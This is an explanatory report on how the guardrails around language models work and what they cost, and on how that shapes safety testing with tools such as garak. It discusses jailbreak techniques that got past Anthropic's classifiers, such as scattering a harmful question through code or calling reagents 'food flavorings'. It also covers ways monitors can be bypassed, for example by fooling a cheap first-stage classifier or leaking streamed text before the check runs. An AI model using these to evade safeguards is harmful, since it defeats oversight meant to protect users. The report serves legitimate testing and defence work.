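# How the cost and delay of layered AI safety systems affect what gets tested

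## What a layered safety system is and how it is tested

A layered safety system is a language model plus separate checks on its inputs, the documents it retrieves and its outputs. Companies add these checks because training a model to refuse harmful requests is not reliable enough on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for monitoring requests to Google's models.

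A single check of this kind is called a rail, a term from NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Other writers say guardrail, filter or safeguard. *guardscope* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, lists several kinds of rail: toolkits that run checks in a set order, models that only classify content, and software that finds and redacts personal data. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* adds services rented from other companies and suggests combining several approaches.

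Testers send a layered safety system prompts that it should refuse and count how often it fails to refuse them. A guardrail may call a model, so one test prompt can trigger five model calls, where a model without guardrails would need one. Knowing what happens between the prompt and the answer therefore helps people plan or judge a test on a fixed budget.

### One request through a company chatbot

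NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a small example, the "ABC bot", which uses a store of company documents to answer questions. An employee might ask it how many days of leave carry over into next year.

The input rails check the question before it reaches the main model. The fullest version of ABC bot has three input rails. The first is a content-safety model that rates the text as safe or unsafe against a list of categories such as violence, weapons and self-harm. The second is a model that checks whether the question is on a permitted topic. The third looks for a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round the safeguards. The first two models have 8 billion parameters each, against 70 billion for the main model, so each needs much less compute to run. An input rail can reject the request, in which case the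 main model never runs. It can also alter the text, for instance by masking private data, and let the rest through, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains.

Some rails use a general-purpose language model instead of a purpose-built one. In NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, the system pastes the request into a prompt that asks whether to block it, and the model answers yes or no. A language model that rules on a request or an answer while the user waits is an in-line judge. If the judge answers yes, the user gets a fixed refusal ("I'm sorry, I can't respond to that") and processing stops. NVIDIA supplies a short prompt for the judge and a long one that spells out what to forbid. The long prompt is more robust but uses more tokens and takes more time. The judge can also block by accident. Some models write out their reasoning before the verdict, and if such a model hits its token limit first, the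 toolkit treats the missing verdict as "unsafe" and blocks the text, which looks the same from outside as catching unsafe content.

Once the leave question passes the input rails, the system searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the request, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) writes this step as x_RAG = T(x, R_k(x)), where x is the request, R_k(x) is the k passages found for it, and T joins the two. The main model receives x_RAG, but the input rails approved only x. A retrieval rail closes that gap by checking the passages. ABC bot's published configuration has no retrieval rail, which is not unusual, since NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input and output rails as the most common. A retrieval rail may look for sensitive data, as in an example in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, or for instructions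 to the model hidden in a document, which Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier is designed to detect. If the rail blocks a passage, the main model answers from what remains, so the employee may get a poorer answer and no hint that a passage is missing.

Next, the main model writes its answer or refuses, since its own training is also a layer. At this stage, the system can also run an activation classifier, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal state. This takes little extra computation because the main model has to compute that state anyway. (Kramár and colleagues, like many others, call this classifier a "probe"; below, a probe is always a kind of test.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company uses activation classifiers for higher-risk uses of that model. If the internal pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer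 while a separate check examines it, then resumes or blocks it.

The output rail comes last. ABC bot sends the answer to the same 8-billion-parameter content-safety model that checked the question. Other chatbots also check that the answer agrees with the retrieved passages, as NVIDIA does in a tutorial. Output rails differ in how much text they receive. NVIDIA's short judge prompt contains only the answer, while its long one also includes the question. Some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced Anthropic's pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, although their first version cost about 50% more to run.

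The cost of a test prompt depends on where the system stops it. A request that fails at the first input rail uses one small model call. If the output rail blocks the answer, the system returns a refusal instead, but it has already run every earlier stage.

A user may see harmful text even when a safety system blocks it. Many chatbots stream their answers, showing text as the model writes it. In the default described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the user receives each chunk of 200 tokens (word fragments) before the output rail checks it. A block then ends the stream, but the offending text is already on the screen. OpenAI's guardrails library does the opposite by default and holds the answer back until all checks finish, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. Microsoft's guardrails for models can also let flagged text through, because an operator can set a control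 to record a risk without blocking the text. A tester who counts detections in a log, rather than what reached the user, will overrate a system that shows text before checking it or only records risks.

Large services can't practically run their best judge model on everything. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two of its judge models says that they can be slow and use a lot of computing power, and that inside the company smaller classifiers select what such a judge reads. This arrangement is called a cascade. A check that uses little computing power runs on all traffic, and one that uses more runs only on what the first finds suspicious. In GPT-6 Astra's cascade, a fast classifier picks out biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics, and a reasoning model then checks those and can block the answer. In one of Anthropic's cascades, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Test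 prompts are suspicious by design, so a far larger share of them will probably reach that stage.

Tool use adds more points where checks can run. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* include a stage between retrieval and output for guardrails on the actions a system takes. Some layers act too late for a short test to detect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection, which works outside the live conversation, among the company's safeguards.

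### One safety test

A test of ABC bot starts with a probe, a set of test prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. The tester's software sends each prompt to the bot and stores the response. Each response is called a generation, and testers collect several per prompt because responses vary. Garak, a free scanner for language models, has by default requested five. In a layered system, the rails add to this variation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* defines both the model and its guardrails as probabilistic, so the same text can pass a rail on one run and fail on the next, and one clean response is weak evidence that the bot handles a prompt safely.

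A scorer, which is separate from the system under test, then decides whether each response was a failure. The scorer may be a list of keywords, a language model or a person. Scoring can cost almost nothing or a great deal. The garak manual shows two keyword scorers grading the same stored responses, without any further calls to the system. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a marking scheme for each question, then used several model calls to mark each response against it.

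What remains is counting. In the garak manual's example 17 of 20 generations were acceptable, a failure rate of 15%. When the prompts are attacks, the figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw out a response the system should have blocked:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + failed attacks)

Attempts that crash count as neither successes nor failures. Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, from the manual of a toolkit for building AI agents, gives an example with six attacks, of which three succeeded, two failed and one ended in an error. It calculates the attack success rate as three out of five, or 60%, and reports the error separately. Dividing by six would have given 50%. Each guardrail is another component that can crash or time out, so the way errors are counted matters more in a layered system than in a bare model.

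The result also depends on what the tester counts. If a tester samples five generations from each of four prompts, three failures among the twenty could all come from one prompt or be spread over three. The attempt budget, which is the number of attacks a tester may try on one harmful request before giving up, also changes the result. OpenAI reports some of Astra's results by attacker budget, where the model succeeds on a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. If each attempt had a 15% chance of succeeding and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 80% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because attempts are not independent when attackers learn from each reply.

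The in-line judge and the scorer are easy to confuse because both may be language models reading the same answer. NVIDIA's test of ABC bot used both kinds of check. Small safety models ran inside the bot, and a separate, powerful model later compared the bot's responses to 215 test interactions with the behaviour NVIDIA expected. NVIDIA advises running the scoring model several times and having people review the cases where it contradicts itself. Both kinds of check cost money, but only the in-line checks protect users, so removing the scorer after the test would not make the bot less safe.

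Both also make mistakes. On an internal test that counted a case as correct only when a model applied several policies to a text without error, OpenAI's larger open judge model got 46.3% of cases right and the company's internal one got 52.2%. Because that standard is strict, the scores do not mean that the judges miss half of all harmful answers. But if a tester uses the same model as the system's judge and as the scorer, a harmful answer that the model misses in the system is likely to be missed again in scoring, and the measured attack success rate will be too low.

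An attack success rate measures only the attacks that the tester ran. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of attack, topics, languages and system paths that a test exercises. For example, with eight kinds of attack, five topics, five languages and two paths through the system, there are 400 combinations. Testing each one with five generations takes 2,000 generations, so a tester who can pay for only 200 covers a tenth of the combinations.

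Of these, the system path is the easiest to forget. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra does not run on one of the company's older programming interfaces. In Microsoft's service, an agent's guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model, so a filter for violent content can check the chat window but not the agent's traffic with its tools, and a test through the chat window would miss the gap.

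A tester can also choose how much of the system to include. A component test covers only part of it. For example, OpenAI ran its published jailbreak tests of Astra on the model without its production safeguards, and notes that they measure only one layer. An end-to-end test sends prompts through the whole system that users interact with, so the tester pays to run every layer.

### Time and money

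Latency is the time a response takes, and cost is the tokens or money it uses. Rails tend to raise both (ABC bot's average response time went from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds), but latency can be reduced without reducing cost. NVIDIA's toolkit can run several input rails at once, which shortens the wait but requires just as many model calls. OpenAI sometimes runs its judge in the background while the user reads, which avoids the delay but not the cost. Reducing latency can also raise cost. If the output rail checks a 1,000-token answer in chunks of 50 tokens instead of 200, the first words can appear sooner, but the rail runs 20 times instead of five.

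Cost usually limits an automated test with a fixed list of prompts more than delay does. Ten thousand responses at 1.5 seconds each take a little over four hours if the tester sends one prompt at a time. Sending 20 at a time takes under 13 minutes and costs the same. garak has a setting for sending prompts in parallel.

Latency limits how much can be tested when attempts cannot run in parallel because each message depends on the last reply, the service caps requests per minute, or the tester is a person. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human attack testing, and at that scale each second of delay adds to the wages paid.

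Who bears the cost depends on who is testing. A company that hosts its own chatbot pays for each rail on every test prompt. An outsider who buys access at a flat price per token may not be charged separately for the rails, and will notice only the delay and the refusals. The operator's costs can be large. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

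### Three claims about cost and testing

The worry that layered systems don't get tested properly rests on three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

The first claim is that layers raise the cost of testing. This can be checked for a given system by counting model calls, tokens and seconds with and without the safety layers. The increase will not always be large. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring everything with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Their own cascade uses an activation classifier and passes only uncertain cases to a language model. It made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

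The second claim is that testers respond to higher costs by testing less. Prices alone cannot establish this, because a tester facing a higher bill might instead find more money, pick a cheaper scorer or test the main model by itself. Establishing it requires records of what testers planned, what they ran and why they dropped the rest. Some testers still test extensively. One part of OpenAI's automated attack testing of Astra with its safeguards on used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. But few outside testers could match OpenAI's computing power, so this example is weak evidence of how they respond.

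The third claim is that defenders, the people who build or run the system, can exploit this. The evidence has to show that a defender can foresee or influence what the tester will skip, and benefits from it, for example because the system passes a test but would have failed a fuller one. A slow or expensive rail is not enough evidence, because rails have an obvious honest purpose. In NVIDIA's test of its own product, the share of policy violations detected rose from 75% with no rails to 98.9% with all of them. The third claim also doesn't depend on the second. If a defender knows that a tester always gives up after ten attempts, the defender could build a system to withstand ten, even if its layers added no expense or delay to the test.

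## Working out what each layer adds to the cost of one test

Safety layers can raise or lower the cost of a test prompt, because a check that blocks the prompt early saves the cost of everything that would have run after it. Whether layers make testing more expensive can therefore vary between tests of the same system. It depends on how often the input rails block the tester's prompts, and on whether the tester measures cost per prompt or per failure found.

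### The cost of one prompt

For a system with an input rail, retrieval, a main model and an output rail, the expected cost of one test prompt is:

expected cost = input rail + (1 − b) × (retrieval + main model + output rail + scorer)

In this formula, b is the share of test prompts that the input rail blocks. Every prompt incurs the cost of the input rail, but only the prompts that get through incur the other costs. The scorer's cost is inside the brackets because a blocked prompt returns a fixed refusal, which the tester's software can recognise by matching the text, without using the scorer.

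Suppose an answer from the main model costs 1 unit, the input rail 0.1, retrieval 0.05, the output rail 0.1 and the scorer 0.5. These figures are invented. Without rails, a test prompt costs 0.05 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.55. If the input rail blocks 70% of prompts, only the other 30% go through the later steps, which cost 1.65 in total. The average cost per prompt is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.595, less than half as much. The layered system is cheaper to test once its input rail blocks more than about 12% of prompts.

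| Invented case | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|
| No rails | 1.55 |
| Rails, nothing blocked at the input | 1.75 |
| Rails, 70% blocked at the input | 0.595 |
| The same, but the scorer also reads the fixed refusals | 0.945 |
| The same as the 0.595 case, but the main model starts before the input rail has finished | up to 1.33 |

The last case is speculative generation, an experimental setting in NVIDIA's toolkit. The main model starts writing its answer as the input rails start checking the request, which hides their delay. If a rail blocks the request, the system cancels or discards the answer, but the operator still pays for the tokens already written. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe, so little is wasted. In a test where the input rail blocks 70% of the prompts, most of the answers could be wasted.

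Testers also send harmless prompts to check whether the system refuses too often. Nearly all of these should pass the input rail, so in this example each costs about 1.75, three times as much as the average attack prompt. An estimate that uses the attack-prompt cost for the whole test will be too low.

A tester with access to the system can replace the invented figures with real ones. NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* describes metrics that record the tokens and duration of each model call and count blocked requests, but they work with only one of the toolkit's two engines. A tester without access often can't even tell which rail a refusal came from.

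### The cost of one failure

Some testers want a failure rate. Others want actual failures, so that they can study and fix them, and for them the useful figure is:

cost per failure found = cost per prompt ÷ attack success rate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the layers cut the attack success rate from 20% to 2%. Finding one failure then costs an average of 7.75 units (1.55 ÷ 0.2) without the layers and about 30 (0.595 ÷ 0.02) with them. With 155 units, a tester could send 100 prompts to the bare model and find about 20 failures, or send 260 prompts to the layered system and find about five.

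Layers are meant to make failures rare, so a higher cost per failure is partly a sign that they work. But it also leaves the tester with fewer failures to study, and five may not be enough to show which kinds of attack get through.

The research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026), and the estimates differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak (one method that works on most harmful requests in a field) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured expert effort instead, and found a fortyfold difference between two models released six months apart for certain kinds of malicious request. These comparisons don't separate the effect of added layers from that of better training in the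 main model.

### What NVIDIA measured

NVIDIA's test of ABC bot, the company chatbot described earlier, compared four configurations on the same 215 interactions. The call counts in this table follow from the published configuration. They exclude retrieval and assume that no rail blocks the prompt.

| Configuration | Model calls | Mean latency (seconds) | Throughput (tokens per second) | Policy violations detected |
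|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rails | 1 | 0.91 | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content-safety check on input and output | 3 | 1.29 | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak check added | 4 | 1.36 | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| Topic check added | 5 | 1.44 | 98.7 | 98.9% |

The number of calls rose fivefold but mean latency rose by only 58%, mostly because the checking models are much smaller than the main model. The compute needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter checker uses about a ninth as much per token as the 70-billion-parameter main model. Three such calls would add about a third to the compute if each handled as many tokens as the main model. The jailbreak check uses even less compute because it runs an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of numbers for a classifier.

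Checkers also write very little, and a safety verdict may be a single word. This saves time because a language model can read a prompt's tokens together but has to write its answer one token at a time. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences that generate more output tokens also take more time and energy.

Throughput fell by only 13%. Given the longer wait, it should have fallen by more than a third if the answers stayed the same length and the figure counted only the main model's tokens. The figure probably includes tokens that the checkers process, so the latencies are a better basis for planning.

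NVIDIA sells the product it tested, and it also wrote the test set. The set is small, so the 9.8 percentage point increase in detection from the topic check amounts to at most 21 interactions. The mean latency includes both blocked and answered requests. Requests blocked at the input finish early, so a user with an ordinary question may wait longer than the mean.

An independent test from March 2026, *Quantifying the Safety Tax* on zihaoliu's personal blog, supports that last point. It put NVIDIA's toolkit around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran 500 prompts through each configuration. Direct attacks took a median of 1,638 milliseconds with the rails and 1,756 without, because the input rail stopped them before the main model started. Harmless requests took roughly 600 to 960 milliseconds longer with the rails. Over all prompts, the median rose by 443 milliseconds, which could be due to chance. That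 is close to NVIDIA's half second but an increase of only 6.8%, because the main model was much slower to begin with.

Token use rose more clearly, from an average of 656 per request to 1,084. The rails also cut the success rate of indirect attacks, in which the harmful instructions are hidden in an email or document, from 28.9% to 10.5%. Dividing the tokens by these rates gives about 2,300 tokens per failure without rails and 10,300 with them. These figures are rough because the token averages cover all the prompts, not just the indirect attacks, but they are consistent with the invented example. No direct attacks succeeded against the rails, so the same calculation isn't possible for them. Two of 110 succeeded against the model with only a safety prompt.

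The blogger also waited 40 seconds between requests to stay under the provider's rate limit. For 500 prompts, these waits add up to over five and a half hours, while the rails add less than four minutes. A tester in this position would save far more time with a higher rate limit than with faster rails.

### What makes a check cheap

The quickest checks give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that Uber runs on requests to its AI agents and on the agents' replies. Each check took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays and other software. The model that runs the checks has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and its verdict is a single token. About 93% of what it reads is a fixed set of instructions that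 the system processes once and stores. In an earlier comparison of candidate models, the same model took a median of 95 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters took 170, so total size is a poor guide to speed.

Faster checks can also be less accurate. The fastest candidate in Uber's comparison, at 81 milliseconds, let through only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber's system also rejects very long prompts before they reach the checking model. An attack that relies on length would be refused at almost no cost, and a tester might wrongly credit the checking model with the block.

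A classifier can be much smaller than Uber's. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, trained one with 142 million parameters to look for hidden instructions in what an agent's tools send back. It took a median of 39 milliseconds per check on one core of an ordinary processor, and 95% of checks finished within about 72 milliseconds. The general-purpose safety models they compared it with have 7 or 8 billion parameters and took 25 to 50 milliseconds, but needed a graphics processor. Hardware costs differ even though the delays are similar, so the costs in the formula can't be worked out from latency alone. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of these checking systems, reports latency and cost per 1,000 prompts separately.

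A check that writes out its reasoning takes more time and tokens. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 600 milliseconds and writes 195 tokens to inspect one step of an agent's work. It averages 4.22 inspections per task, which adds about 2.5 seconds and 825 tokens. That is only 7% of the task's running time, because the agent itself is slow. For agents, the number of steps matters as much as the time and tokens each check uses. Dingeto and Leeney's classifier runs once per tool response, so a task with 20 responses needs 20 checks.

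Running checks in parallel shortens the wait but can raise the cost of prompts that the rails block. When rails run in sequence, a block by one means the later ones don't run, whereas in parallel they have all started by then. NVIDIA recommends parallel running in production but advises against it during development and testing, because problems are easier to trace in sequence. It also warns that parallel running can change the result when a rail rewrites the request, so anyone who tests such a system in sequence should repeat at least a few prompts with the production setting.

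Activation classifiers save the most compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter checker needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that activation classifiers detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. That work had not yet tested them against attackers who targeted them directly. Kramár and colleagues found that some designs trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. The simplest design missed 99% of attacks placed in long prompts, while the one they selected for further tests missed 3%.

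### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ combines an activation classifier with a cascade to guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is the best-documented case of a safety layer becoming much cheaper to run, and Anthropic tested each stage of its design with human attackers.

The system's predecessor used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Attackers got past them by scattering the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and having the model put them together, or by having the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". Anthropic responded with the single "exchange classifier" described earlier, which reads the answer together with the request and was harder to fool.

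Anthropic then put a smaller classifier, which used about a third of the compute, in front of the large one. This is the cascade mentioned earlier, in which the first classifier passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, it cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Much of that reduction came from the improvements, since the updated large classifier alone used a third of the compute of the earlier version.

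The final design replaces the small classifier with an activation classifier, which smooths its score over successive tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the activation classifier. Anthropic ran this design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. About 5.5% of traffic reached the Haiku classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of requests.

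| System | Classifier compute (predecessor = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving in Anthropic's summary of the work compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the predecessor, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first version of the classifiers. At 1%, the classifiers hardly affect the price of an ordinary request.

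The attack testing took an estimated 1,736 hours. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions that each earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. The testers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that got answers to all eight questions. An attack that does so may still exist. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with much effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

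Between the predecessor and the final system, the compute for an ordinary request fell by nearly a fifth, if the 23.7% figure is a fair guide to the predecessor. But the number of attack queries per high-risk vulnerability rose from about 53,000 to 198,000, so the compute used per vulnerability roughly tripled. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, however. If the two systems had been equally weak and each query an independent try, chance would have produced a gap this favourable to the final system about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the bounties and the questions during this period.

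Compute is a small part of the cost of a test like this. The testers made about 114 attempts an hour, or one every 32 seconds. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, their time would cost about $87,000. An extra second of delay on every attempt would add 55 hours, or 3%, to that time. The testers could think while they waited, so they would probably lose less than this.

### What attack prompts cost in a cascade

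The savings from a cascade are averages over ordinary traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage cascade as:

cost = cheap check + f × costly check

Here f is the share of harmless requests that the cheap check passes on. The sum leaves out harmful requests because they make up a negligible part of production traffic. In a safety test, harmful requests may make up most of the traffic, and f then has to be the share of those requests that the check passes on.

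The figures above measure production traffic only, so we have to infer how much difference this makes. In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of ordinary requests, so an ordinary request cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a call to the large classifier. Anthropic set the cheap classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of examples from its own attack tests. If the cheap classifier passed on 95% of a tester's prompts, each prompt would cost about 0.33 + 0.95 = 1.28 calls, or three times as much.

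The ratio is larger for the final system because its activation classifier costs next to nothing and the Haiku classifier accounts for almost all the expense. Raising the share passed on from 5.5% to 95% would multiply the cost of the checks by about 17, so they would add about 17% to the cost of running the main model instead of 1%. The total cost of a test prompt would rise by only about a sixth. If the classifiers stopped most of the attacks before Claude wrote much, the total could still be lower than for an ordinary request.

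Some cascades avoid even this increase. The one that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini sends a case to a language model only when the activation classifier is uncertain, which was 8% of cases in one version. The classifier handles the rest alone, including prompts that score high enough to be clear attacks. An obvious attack therefore costs no more to check than a harmless request. Subtle attacks are more likely to leave the classifier uncertain, so a test using them would cost more than one using crude attacks.

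A lightweight check can also miss attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker can get the weak classifier to label a prompt harmless, the prompt never reaches the strong one. Screening these attacks takes the least compute, so a test that includes them need not use much, though finding them is expensive.

OpenAI's cascades sort by topic, so a harmless biology question, sent to check for excessive refusals, would cost as much to screen as an attack. The same prompts may also cost the company more to screen in the first weeks after a model's launch than later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company often launches a new model with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of the reasoning model, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

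## Pricing a full scan and seeing what its faster settings leave out

A full safety scan sends tens of thousands of prompts, so even an extra half second on each can add up. The free scanner garak is a useful example because its documentation gives the size of a default scan and describes the settings that speed it up. Some of these settings run the same tests faster, while others save time by testing less.

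### How a scan reaches 80,000 requests

garak's guide to faster runs puts a default scan at 80,000 requests or more. Three numbers multiply to give that total:

requests = probes × prompts per probe × generations per prompt

The current version of garak has more than 190 probes and by default runs all except a few marked inactive. Some probes have only a handful of fixed prompts, while many of the larger ones cap their prompts at 256 by default. Garak sends each prompt to the system five times, so the example result of 840/840 on its package page would mean that the system handled 168 prompts acceptably every time.

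At five generations per prompt, 80,000 requests come from 16,000 different prompts. That averages about 84 prompts for each of the 190 probes, so most probes are probably well under the cap.

The total number of prompts changes as the maintainers add probes, so it helps to count them before paying for a scan. garak includes a blank target that returns empty text, and a dry run against it should show how many prompts the planned settings produce. The report file lists each attempt twice, once when the responses arrive and once after scoring, so counting both entries would double the total. The dry run will miscount prompts for probes that use the system's replies to write their next attack, because the blank target's replies are empty.

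### The price in hours and tokens

ABC bot, the chatbot that NVIDIA tested, took an average of 0.91 seconds to respond without rails and 1.44 seconds with all of them. At those speeds, 80,000 requests take this long:

| | No rails | All rails |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 20.2 hours | 32 hours |
| 32 requests at a time | 38 minutes | 60 minutes |

The rails add nearly 12 hours to the serial scan. If a tester had only the 20.2 hours that the scan took without rails, they could send about 50,600 requests with the rails on, 37% fewer than in the full scan. This could easily happen by accident, because garak doesn't run in parallel by default.

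It is also easy to avoid, because sending two requests at a time would finish the full scan of the guarded system in 16 hours.

A limit on spending is harder to get around, because running more requests at once doesn't reduce the total number of tokens. In the blogger's test described earlier, rails raised average token use from 656 to 1,084 per request. Over 80,000 requests, that would be 52 million tokens without rails and 87 million with them. A tester who could pay for only 52 million tokens would have to cut the scan of the guarded system by 39%.

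These prices are rough. Most of garak's prompts are attacks, so the input rails would probably stop more prompts early than they did in NVIDIA's test, and the average response could take less than 1.44 seconds.

### What a real run adds

According to garak's maintainers, serial scans often take days and sometimes weeks. A two-week scan of 80,000 requests averages 15 seconds per request, about ten times as long as ABC bot took. On a system this slow, rails that added half a second to each response would add about 11 hours, only 3.3% of two weeks.

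Long answers are one reason for the difference, and testers can cap their length. The sample code in TrustyAI's *Out-Of-Tree Llama Stack provider for Garak Red-teaming*, the manual for a package that runs garak inside a framework for AI applications, sets a limit of 100 tokens. This saves computation, but the scan misses any harmful text that would have come later in the answer.

Attacks that build up over several turns take longer still, because each message has to wait for the last reply. Ten turns at ABC bot's speed take at least 14.4 seconds, plus the time the attacking model needs to write its messages. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, resends the whole conversation at every turn by default in several of its multi-turn attacks. If every message and reply is the same length, the system reads ten times as much text over ten turns as it would for ten separate prompts. A rail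 that checks the whole conversation has to read all of that text too.

Probes that need a language model to develop their attacks can also limit parallel running. garak's developers recommend running these probes one request at a time, particularly if the model is on the tester's own machine. If 5% of the 80,000 requests came from such probes, those 4,000 requests would take 96 minutes, and the rest would take 57 minutes at 32 at a time. The scan would take over two and a half hours instead of one hour.

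Rate limits can cancel the benefit of running requests in parallel. A scan that keeps 32 requests going at once sends the guarded ABC bot about 1,330 requests a minute. If the service allowed only 60 a minute, the scan would take 22 hours with or without rails. At the blogger's pace of one request every 40 seconds, it would take 37 days. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers of leading models often share a single rate-limited connection, and that some now get days with a model instead of weeks. An NVIDIA tutorial for its own service built on garak runs only two probes, partly to make rate limiting less likely. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a tester who did the same would skip about 99% of the probes.

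Scoring also takes time, and garak does it after each probe finishes. According to garak's FAQ, most of its scorers, called detectors, use a classifier or search for keywords. If scoring took a tenth of a second per response, 80,000 responses would take 2.2 hours. That would add little to a 32-hour scan but would more than triple the length of a one-hour scan.

### Settings that only shorten the wait

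garak's maintainers recommend 32 parallel attempts for a system that runs on a remote server. The actual speed-up will be less than 32-fold. garak finishes one probe before starting the next, and it still collects the five responses to each prompt one after another. A probe with ten prompts can therefore keep only ten requests running at once.

A tester can get around this by splitting the scan into separate jobs, one per probe, and merging the reports with a tool that garak provides. Ten such jobs, each running 32 attempts in parallel, could send 320 requests at once, so it is best to warn the service's operator beforehand.

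A second setting sends copies of the same prompt at the same time. With five generations, it can speed up the scan at most fivefold, from 32 hours to 6.4. In practice testers have to choose between the two settings, and the first is usually faster.

Some services can also save time by returning several responses to a single request, but this may distort the test results in a layered system. If the input rail checks the prompt once and the main model then writes five answers, the tester has sampled the main model five times but the rail only once. A rail that misses a prompt one time in five would then appear to catch it either every time or never.

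Sending prompts in parallel leaves the test unchanged only if the system can handle the load. garak resends requests that time out, but a rail inside the system could also time out, and the system might then block the text or let it through. A tester can check for this by repeating a sample of prompts one at a time and comparing the results.

Moving the system to a remote server can also speed up the scan. A model on the tester's own machine usually has to answer one request at a time, because there is seldom room for a second copy. The move doesn't reduce coverage if the remote system uses the same model, rails and settings.

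### Settings that change the test

garak's *config* documentation describes "system" options, which include the parallel settings, as ones that don't affect the security assessment. The number of generations and the cap on prompts are "run" options. The table shows how each change would affect the 32-hour scan of the guarded system.

| Change | Requests | Time | What the scan loses |
|---|---|---|---|
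| 32 attempts in parallel | 80,000 | 1 hour at best | Nothing |
| Three generations | 48,000 | 19.2 hours | Some intermittent failures |
| Two generations | 32,000 | 12.8 hours | More intermittent failures |
| One generation | 16,000 | 6.4 hours | Any sign that responses vary |
| Lower cap on prompts | Depends on the probes | Depends on the probes | Variety within each kind of attack |
| Fewer probes | Depends on the probes | Depends on the probes | Whole kinds of attack |

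Reducing the number of generations per prompt gives the most predictable saving because it shrinks every probe by the same proportion. Going from five to three would offset the whole delay from the rails. The maintainers recommend at least two, since a single response can miss behaviour that appears only some of the time. Rails add their own variation, which makes repeated responses more important.

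Fewer generations per prompt also leave less data for statistics. garak needs at least 30 samples to calculate a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain a failure rate is. If each response counts as one sample, a probe needs six prompts to reach 30 at five generations per prompt, but 15 prompts at two.

Lowering the cap on prompts shortens only the probes that have more prompts than the new cap. Cutting it from 256 to 128 would remove nothing from a probe with 50 prompts and about a quarter of the prompts from one with 168. Some probes also ignore the cap, which is a soft limit. A lower cap keeps every kind of attack in the scan but makes the failure rates of the larger probes less accurate.

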